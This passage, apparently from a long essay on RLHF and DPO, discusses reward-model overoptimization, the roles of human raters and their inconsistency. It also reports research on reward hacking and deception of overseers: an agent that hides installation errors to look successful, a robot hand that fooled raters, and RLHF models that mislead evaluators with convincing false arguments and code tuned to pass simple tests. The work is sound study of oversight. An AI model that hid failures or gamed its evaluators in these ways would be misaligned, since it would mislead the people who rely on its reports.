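Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so it is a natural place to look for an escape. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the rule used above, that the best policy for a given reward multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β). Turning the rule around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

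reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the constant. In the three-answer example with λ at 0.1, training raised the probability of Answer 1 from 0.49 to 0.784 and lowered that of Answer 2 from 0.49 to 0.130. The logarithms of the two ratios of trained to starting probability differ by about 1.8. Multiplying that by 0.1 gives 0.18, the gap between the answers' rewards of 0.54 and 0.36. Anyone who has both the starting and the trained model can therefore work out what reward the training implied.

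DPO puts this implied gap into the loss that developers otherwise use to fit a reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(new/starting probability of the chosen answer) − β × log(new/starting probability of the rejected answer))

Training adjusts the language model itself to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It doesn't sample new answers or score them with a separate function, so the second step of the fixed-checker argument fails as written.

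The conclusion still holds, at least under ideal conditions. DPO has the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty, and it reaches the same solution given enough comparisons and a flexible enough policy. If raters favor the spurious feature and their comparisons cover all three answers, DPO with β at 0.02 also gives Answer 3 in 86% of cases. The recorded comparisons replace the reward model as the fixed standard, and the raters are again absent during training.

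DPO has problems of its own under less ideal conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a case with three answers and two comparisons. One comparison favors A over B, the other favors B over A, and neither includes C. A policy that gives A and B half the time each minimizes the loss, but so does one that always gives C, because the loss depends only on how likely A is relative to B. In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, quality as judged by GPT-4 generally rose and then fell as the researchers let DPO move the policy further from its starting point, much as it does in RLHF.

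A separate reward model can even be an advantage over DPO. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) consider three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with only one adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the answers in the proportions e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the mean reward is 2. Suppose most of the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters mostly prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. At θ = 0.1, the mean reward has fallen to about 1.97.

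The comparisons in this case are unlimited and unbiased. A separate reward model fitted to them would learn that the second answer is best, and training against it would lower θ. Real language models have billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so a milder form of the problem can remain. DPO's result can then depend on which pairs the developers happened to show raters, as well as on what the raters thought of them.

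### In defense of the fixed reward model

Defenders of RLHF can point out that the KL penalty is meant to prevent this kind of exploitation, and in the three-answer example, setting λ to 0.1 largely does. But the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not whether it has moved toward better answers. A policy that always gave Answer 1, the best possible outcome, would have a KL divergence of 0.71. Training with λ at 0.05 moves the policy slightly further, to 0.81, and it gives Answer 3 in 23% of cases.

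A developer also has to choose λ, and can't do so from the reward alone, because the reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall. In the example, mean quality peaks near λ = 0.09, which the developer can find only by measuring quality in some other way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such declines in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model in place of human raters. The KL penalty is a good reason to think the damage can be small, but the reward model is still a verifier, and the penalty is needed because that verifier is unreliable.

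Another defense is that a reward model generalizes, so it does more than repeat the raters' choices. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of routes through a network of points. The preferred route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start, and the other did not. On pairs held back from training, a standard reward model picked the valid route 98% of the time. An implicit one, which computes its scores from a language model's probabilities as in DPO, was right 99.3% of the time, although the underlying language model could not produce a single valid route.

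But how a reward model generalizes depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to the raters. Razin and colleagues also fitted both types to the same preferences over ordinary chatbot answers. The standard type usually held up better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, because the implicit type relied more on particular words. On math and code, the implicit type did as well or better. This difference presumably does not reflect a change in what the raters meant. Even 98% accuracy on held-back pairs is an average over answers sampled in advance, while training concentrates on whichever answers score highest. The 92% accuracy in the three-answer example did not prevent this problem. Generalization makes a reward model useful for answers that nobody has rated, but it cannot guarantee that the scores match what raters would have given.

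The best defense is that a fixed checker can encode intent. Program synthesis has long had to deal with incomplete specifications. *Program Synthesis from Partial Traces* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a user supplies recordings of what a program should do. A program that merely replays the recordings satisfies this specification, but the paper notes that the user probably wants one that also handles new cases. It therefore uses a cost function to steer the search among the programs that fit. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) goes further and treats a user's examples as evidence of what they had in mind. Its synthesizer looks for the program that would have led a sensible person to choose these particular examples, and in a user study people communicated more effectively with it than with one that took the examples literally. By the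 same reasoning, if someone asks for a number "at least x and at least y", a program that returns the larger number is a better guess than one that returns the sum of the two absolute values, because someone who wanted that sum would be unlikely to ask for it that way.

A reward model can do something similar when it infers a general standard from thousands of particular choices. Gans's theorem shows that training on the model is safe if that inference is right. This refutes the fourth step as a general claim, because a policy that converges on a fixed function can converge on what people meant. But the defense cannot show that a given reward model has inferred the right standard. Querying the model more often won't settle that, any more than further counterexamples from the checker would have revealed that 8 is not the larger of 3 and 5.

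## Whose judgment the comparisons record

A reward model can infer the right standard only if the raters' choices reflect it, which depends on whose standard the raters apply. They might pick the answer the developers would pick, the one they like better themselves, or the one they think most users would prefer. The resulting data look the same, but developers can learn different things from them. This allows a third position, that whether comparisons validate or verify depends on the role developers give the raters.

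### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to look at. If the developers disagree with a rater's choice, they have no reason to defer to it.

Raters' choices can serve as evidence, giving developers a reason to change their minds about a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Their choices can instead carry authority because of who the raters are. Coyne compares these raters to a "mini-legislature", a representative sample of the public whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when developers think the decisions are mistaken. Developers would probably have to consent to this authority, and Coyne notes that they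 seldom do so explicitly.

Each role calls for a different way of choosing, instructing and checking raters:

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People likely to judge as the developers would | Experts for facts, a representative group for community views | A random or representative sample of the public |
| What to ask | "Which best fits company policy?" | Whether the answer is true, or whether most people would find it offensive | Whether the system should be able to produce the answer |
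| How to check | Agreement with the developers' own labels, or among raters | Agreement among raters for facts, but not for community views | Neither kind of agreement |

Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. Removing raters who disagree with the developers makes sense under extension, but it also removes the independence that the other two roles need. Coyne allows an exception when the developers themselves want raters to follow an outside standard, such as whatever users find helpful. In that case, developers should choose raters who are good at recognizing what users find helpful, even if the raters' role is to extend the developers' judgment.

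Coyne's framework implies a trade-off between rater roles, although Coyne does not ask which of them amount to validation. Raters who copy the developers' judgments carry designer intent into training, including parts nobody has written down, but they cannot tell the developers they are wrong. Independent raters can, but they convey designer intent less faithfully.

For illustration, suppose the developers are right about what users need on 90 pairs of answers and wrong on 10. Copying raters reproduce the developers' choice 90% of the time, while independent raters pick the answer that users need 80% of the time. With one rater per pair, the expected numbers of correct choices are:

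| | Developers right (90 pairs) | Developers wrong (10 pairs) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying raters | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Independent raters | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The two sets of choices are about equally good as training data. But the copying raters confirm the developers' mistake on 9 of the 10 pairs, while the independent raters contradict it on 8. The independent raters also reject the developers' choice on 18 pairs where the developers are right. To benefit, the developers must label the same pairs themselves and find the 8 mistakes among the 26 disagreements.

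Using five independent raters per pair makes the search easier. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will disagree with the developers on about 15 pairs, and the developers will be wrong on about 9 of them. Independent raters can therefore provide validation, but this requires several opinions per pair and someone to investigate the disagreements.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant

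Two projects started from nearly opposite ideas of what raters were for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes similar work at Anthropic.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
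|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | Mostly US crowdworkers, with about 20 people producing some 80% of the data at first |
| Selection | Agreement with researchers, among other tests | Quality and variety of the raters' own writing |
| Meaning of "helpful" | Detailed criteria written by the researchers | Largely left to the raters |
| Author of the prompt | Usually an OpenAI customer | The rater |
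| Difficult cases | Shared chat room with researchers | Slack channel with researchers |
| Reported agreement | About 73% between raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |

OpenAI's researchers ranked a set of answers and compared each candidate labeler's rankings with their own. They also compared judgments of which texts were sensitive, and applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement to both tests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences". Coyne therefore classifies InstructGPT as extension.

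The classification is slightly too simple, because the researchers also asked raters to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted. This resembles Coyne's exception, in which developers want raters to follow an outside standard. But the raters usually had to guess a stranger's intentions from the prompt alone, and the researchers had selected them partly because their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own.

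One of InstructGPT's faults shows how a developer's mistake can reach a model through raters who follow instructions. Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their own instruction to raters to reward "epistemic humility". If they are right, the raters did what the researchers asked, and the reward model learned from their choices to favor hedging. The researchers could not have discovered from those choices that they had asked for too much.

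Raters could also follow their training instructions perfectly without capturing everything the researchers wanted. During training, raters prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers had postponed training the model to refuse harmful requests because it required difficult design decisions.

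The researchers revised their instructions as they better understood what they wanted to measure. For example, they stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use it. NASA's account of validation includes a similar power to revise, but here the researchers held it rather than the raters.

Bai and colleagues write that their goal was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean". They looked for raters who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, guessing that these people would also judge its answers well, and did not filter raters by agreement. Each rater wrote a message, saw two replies and chose one to continue with. This gave the raters an advantage over InstructGPT's because they knew what they had wanted from each request, though they were often inventing requests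 as part of a paid task.

Coyne classifies this project as evidence, but the raters did not judge entirely on their own. Anthropic gave them detailed guidance with examples. In one, the assistant quotes a flight price that it has no way to look up, and the guidance calls this "a terrible response". The researchers also discussed difficult cases with a selected group of raters on Slack. Coyne criticizes these discussions for diluting the raters' judgment with the researchers' own.

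Raters didn't always follow the researchers' guidance. The researchers told them to treat web links with great suspicion because the model often made links up, yet raters often preferred answers with links that led nowhere. They may have disagreed with the guidance or simply not checked the links.

The 73% and 63% in the table are not directly comparable, because they measure agreement between different people on different answers. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. If two raters each match a common standard with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a p of about 0.84, so each rater would differ from that standard on roughly one pair in six.

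Developers disagree with each other too. Ouyang and colleagues report that in an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, the same rate as InstructGPT's raters. On many pairs, the developers have no single judgment for raters to copy. The idea that raters extend the developers' judgment is therefore more useful for describing general priorities than for settling close calls.

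### Behavior documents and rater instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are both public, but they do not by themselves show which passages raters read, what examples come with them, or what raters should do if they think a passage is wrong. The older papers are more informative because both print excerpts from the raters' instructions. For many current models, outsiders cannot tell whether raters are extending the developers' judgment or providing independent evidence.

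Researchers have, however, studied how people apply a published document. In *SpecEval* (2025), paid raters verified model answers against individual statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, marking each answer as compliant or not "only according to the statement".

The raters' agreement looked low when the researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

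*SpecEval* attributes the low kappa values to the large share of compliant answers. If two raters each mark 95% of answers as compliant, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is only 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.05, even though they rarely disagree.

Each rater's average kappa with AI judges was at least as high as with the other human raters. If a rater's job is only to apply a written statement, an AI judge may do it about as well. In that case, the stronger reason to pay people is to learn something the statement doesn't contain.

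Raters can agree very often when they judge whether an answer meets a written requirement. In *SpecAlign* (2026), two computer science PhD students and an AI judge examined pairs in which one answer was supposed to satisfy a specification and the other to violate it. On average, any two of the three agreed 95.6% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's raters. But there were only three raters, and clear violations are easier to judge than two decent answers to a customer's question. The comparison suggests that a written standard makes raters agree more, but it doesn't show how much more.

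### When raters depart from principles

Researchers can also use a written standard to assess choices that raters made without it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* measures raters' discretion, the room they have to decide when principles conflict or don't cover the case, in two public datasets: the harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's project and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University.

The researchers borrowed 21 principles from a project on public input into AI rules, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each principle and each pair of answers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer followed the principle better, with the option of choosing neither. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

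- Consensus: at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- Conflict: some principles favor one answer, and some favor the other.
- Indifference: no principle favors either answer.

The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of the pairs. Even when there was a consensus among the principles, raters went against it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the Peking University data.

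The study's description of these choices as arbitrary is stronger than the evidence supports. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favored, and the raters had not been given the list of principles. A consensus can also rest on just one of the 21 principles, and that principle may not be what the raters were asked to judge. Anthropic's harmlessness task asked raters to identify the more harmful answer, but a pair from that task still counts as a consensus if "be helpful" was the only principle that favored either answer.

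Some of the raters who went against a consensus may also have been right. If a list of principles is incomplete or badly suited to a case, validation means noticing this and choosing the other answer. The 28.9% therefore mixes careless choices, different readings of the principles, GPT-4o's errors and well-founded objections, and the comparisons do not show how much each contributes.

The raters' priorities are clearer where principles conflict. For each pair of principles, the researchers counted how often raters sided with one over the other, then fitted a score to every principle, using the same sigmoid formula that turns comparisons into rewards. In Anthropic's data, the raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle won every conflict.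 The ranking is roughly what one would expect from a task about harm.

The researchers compared two rankings by calculating the share of principle pairs whose order differed. If one rater ranks safety first, helpfulness second and free speech third, and another swaps the first two, they differ on one pair out of three, or 33%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs.

In the Peking University data, raters' ranking of principles varied with the question they were asked. When they chose the more helpful answer, the ranking implied by their choices differed from the one implied by their general preferences on 25.6% of principle pairs. When they chose the safer answer, it differed on 32.1%. These comparisons may not all cover the same answers, but they are some evidence that raters' apparent values depend partly on what developers ask them.

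The researchers also trained reward models on each dataset and used them to train two language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They then compared each one's ranking with that of the human raters:

| Share of principle pairs ranked differently from the raters | Anthropic data | Peking University data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
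| Llama policy before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama policy after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral policy before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral policy after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models' priorities were fairly close to the raters'. The models contradicted the principles' consensus somewhat less often than the raters in Anthropic's data did (about 22% versus 28.9%). One likely reason is that a reward model averages over many choices, so one-off mistakes partly cancel out. Similarly, on a sample of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers.

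The policies, by contrast, ended up about as far from the raters as they started, and all four changes are within the margin of error. Taken at face value, this would mean that the reward model picked up the raters' priorities but the policies did not.

A less worrying explanation is that RLHF had trained each policy to write answers, while the researchers asked it to judge which of two answers was better. A policy could learn to write less harmful answers without getting better at judging pairs. The small models may also have struggled with the question. The trained Mistral policy went against the consensus in 9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 60% in the Peking University data, a gap its values can't easily explain. The study shows that a faithful reward model does not guarantee a faithful policy, but it doesn't establish how the trained policies behave when they answer users.

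### Raters who contradict themselves

Developers can copy or learn from a rater's judgment only if the rater has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't have one, especially on questions about values. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

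They looked for such cases in two datasets in which people gave scores rather than choosing between answers. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

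These examples are extreme. When PluriHarms raters scored two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other, while 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies were not random, so they can't be expected to largely cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

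This does not show that the new verdicts were better. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, since a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also did not test whether removing these raters would improve a reward model. Choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring one out of 100. The researchers accept that many comparisons between answers that clearly differ in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They add that if a rater picks answer A 75% of the time, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference.

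Consistency is not enough either, because two raters can pass every test of consistency while answering different questions. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The risk is greater when developers leave the meaning of "helpful" to the raters, as Anthropic largely did. Some apparent differences in values may then come from raters defining the word differently.

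Having raters judge the same pair twice, some weeks apart, is nevertheless a useful check when their judgments are meant to serve as evidence. It penalizes only raters who change their answers. If developers instead test raters against the developers' own labels, they will reject anyone who disagrees with them, including people who have noticed a real mistake.

Working conditions may also affect raters' choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress, such as from reading disturbing material, could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. They have proposed tests but not yet run them, and they note that the data available to outside researchers usually lack direct measures of workload, breaks and what raters had seen beforehand.

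### Separating instructions from taste

Raters may agree because they follow the same instructions or because they have the same tastes, and a high agreement rate doesn't show which. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned was common to the raters. Either shared instructions or shared tastes could explain this result.

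Another group of raters, who had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, about as often as the original raters did. The screening is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The instructions still could, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the effect of different instructions needs more study. Four years later, Coyne still lists this as a question for future research.

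An experiment could test whether raters' choices reflect their own preferences or the developers' instructions. Developers would randomly assign raters to three groups and show every group the same pairs of answers. One group would choose by personal preference, another would follow the developers' document, and a third would follow a version of the document with one priority reversed. Some raters would judge the same pairs again weeks later. The pairs would have to include cases where the document and most people's preferences favor different answers, because otherwise both would predict the same choice.

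Take the earlier choice between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor", and suppose the document favors the doctor. These invented results show what each explanation would predict:

| Share choosing "See a doctor" | Own preference | Document | Reversed priority | Same choice weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions drive choices | 30% | 85% | 15% | Usually |
| Personal taste drives choices | 30% | 35% | 28% | Usually |
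| Raters have no settled view | 50% | 50% | 50% | About half the time |

If choices follow whichever document raters receive, the raters are mostly verifying answers against it. If choices barely change, they contain information from outside the document, but developers would still need to check whether the raters' tastes match the users' needs. Real results would probably fall in between and vary by topic, with instructions mattering more for refusals, say, than for the tone of a poem.

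Validation would benefit most from raters who have read and understood the document and still choose against it each time they see the same pair. Developers could ask these raters for their reasons and then decide whether to change the document. A pipeline that selects raters for agreement with the developers would tend to exclude them before they made any comparisons.

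## What raters can see when they compare answers

Raters who share the developers' goal can still approve the wrong behavior if they can't see what happened. In 2017, in the same project that produced the backflip, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged the results from video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the raters approved.

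OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Clearer instructions would not have helped, because the raters already knew what a grasp was. But somebody first had to notice that the hand was holding nothing, which developers can check in a simulation by looking up the position of every object. When a language model has searched the web, run commands on a computer or summarized a long report, finding out what really happened can take far longer than reading the answer.

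### Comparing what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of raters with limited sight. One of their examples is a ChatGPT user who gives an answer a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages it draws on. In their model, a comparison works like this:

1. The policy acts, and the rater sees only part of what happens, such as a log file.
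2. The rater forms a belief about the rest, giving a probability to each course of events that could lie behind the log.
3. The rater averages the values of these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the average with that of the other option.

The average is the apparent value of what the policy did. Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with apparent values in place of scores, leaving out a factor for how consistently they choose. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the raters had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns apparent value, and training against it favors the policy that looks best to raters.

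Lang and colleagues define two errors and two kinds of bad behavior:

- Overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't.
- Underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value, or zero if it doesn't.
- Deceptive inflation means that a policy looks better to the rater than a reference policy and causes more overestimation error on average.
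- Overjustification means that a policy is truly worse than the reference policy but causes less underestimation error on average. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour going through it in detail. The advisor learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan. The definition of "deceptive" refers only to values and errors, so it does not require the policy to intend anything.

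The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and would not select some policy that is. Compared with that optimal policy, the selected one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic, since on average

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

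The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the optimal policy but a lower true value, so it must have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both. More overestimation error with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation error with a lower true value is called overjustification.

### Hidden error messages

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The rater would subtract 1 more point for a hidden failure if they could see it.

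Suppose the rater sees a log that lists only the driver and thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure. The apparent value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
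| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA succeeded | Driver installed, CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

A rater who saw everything would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 27% of the time. A rater who sees only the log prefers it 88% of the time. If CUDA installs successfully in half of all attempts, the agent's three options compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
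|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and failures happen half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5 points. This is deceptive inflation, even though the rater has the right values, reasons sensibly and suspects the agent half the time.

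More suspicion would help here. If the rater thinks the probability that a silent log hides a failure is above 5/6, hiding errors looks worse than showing them, and RLHF selects the best policy. But too much suspicion can also lead RLHF to a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which has a true value of 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the rater would otherwise suspect it of hiding a failure. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value by 3.5 points.

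Lang and colleagues also fitted reward functions to a simulated rater's choices. In this example, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to showing them, and the switch came exactly where the theory predicted. Real raters, unlike the simulated one, don't calculate averages over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues regard their assumption that raters do this as optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They add that direct preference optimization has the same weakness, because it too learns from choices based on apparent value. The theorem shows how RLHF goes wrong when raters' limited view leads it to the wrong policy, but finding out how often that happens requires empirical work.

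### Knowing what the rater believed

Developers could correct for raters' limited view if they knew what each rater believed. For example, if they knew that a rater thought the robot hand was holding the object, they could count the approval as evidence for grasping the object rather than for hovering in front of the camera.

Lang and colleagues tried this by giving the simulated rater's beliefs to the program that fits the reward function. In four test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the hidden-error example above, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed errors, so the program can learn only an average value for the two kinds of success from the rater's choices. A reward function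 that gives a huge bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed fits every comparison as well as the correct one.

Real raters also don't have a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. To work out what the rater values, developers would need to know:

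- which features matter to the rater
- how strongly each feature is present in everything the AI might do
- how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present, given what the rater sees
- any limits on what the rater could value, such as caring equally about two situations that are mirror images of each other

The feedback then only has to show how much the rater likes or dislikes each feature. One of the paper's examples, with numbers added, shows when this works. Suppose a rater gives valid code 1 point and would subtract 3 for a vulnerability. If the rater overlooks a vulnerability in a valid program, the program gets 1 point. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any program, the scores would be the same whether a vulnerability was worth −3 or +3, and no analysis of them could tell which.

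In a second valid program, the rater spots a vulnerability and gives a score of −2. Developers can infer from the difference between the two scores that a vulnerability lowers the score by 3. If they know that the rater missed a vulnerability in the first program, they can correct its score from 1 to −2. Raters can therefore often miss a kind of flaw without ruining the data, as long as they sometimes notice it and developers know when they don't.

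Developers may not need to know the rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate description is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity about the values. They suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations as the features of this description. To represent what the rater believes, developers might instruct the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they ran no experiments. The proposal would also require developers to shift much of their trust from the raters to an AI model that is supposed to represent what the raters missed.

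### Wrong answers that people accept

The theory leaves open whether RLHF makes language models more misleading to real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long passages. They chose tasks with known correct answers so that they could check people's verdicts.

| | Question answering | Programming |
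|---|---|---|
| What the model produced | A choice between two answers, with an argument for it | A Python program |
| Evaluators | 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students with Python experience |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Help available | The passage | A tool for writing and running tests |
| Standard of correctness | Verdict of 3 to 5 people with no time limit | About 34 tests per problem |

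The evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per task, before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced an output, and earned more for correct verdicts. For question answering, the researchers trained one model against a general reward model, fitted to public votes from Chatbot Arena, and another against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of this task. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

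| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' verdicts ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

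Carelessness does not seem to explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

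Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with the true correctness of each output as the reward, and evaluated the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. Acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain why the models became so misleading when the reward was a flawed substitute for correctness.

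This comparison doesn't show where the flaw came from. The task-specific reward model was based on judgments from people who had no time limit, so haste can't explain its flaw. Those people may have fallen for bad arguments anyway, or the reward model may have learned their standard poorly. In programming, the researchers built the weakness into the reward by basing it on two simple tests, so it is not surprising that the model learned to pass simple tests. They argue that this reward was a realistic substitute for evaluators' judgments. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between evaluators and the full set of tests.

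The final evaluation was also demanding. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators had three minutes, so they could only skim or look for the relevant part. They also judged one output at a time, whereas a rater who sees two conflicting answers side by side has at least a hint that one is wrong. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people accept wrong answers from the much larger models of 2026.

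The automatically checked rewards now common in mathematics and coding are close to the better reward. But developers rely on human comparisons mostly where no such check exists, and they can't easily run this experiment there either. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who inspect a few outputs themselves may be misled in the same way as their raters.

### Time and expertise in paid rating

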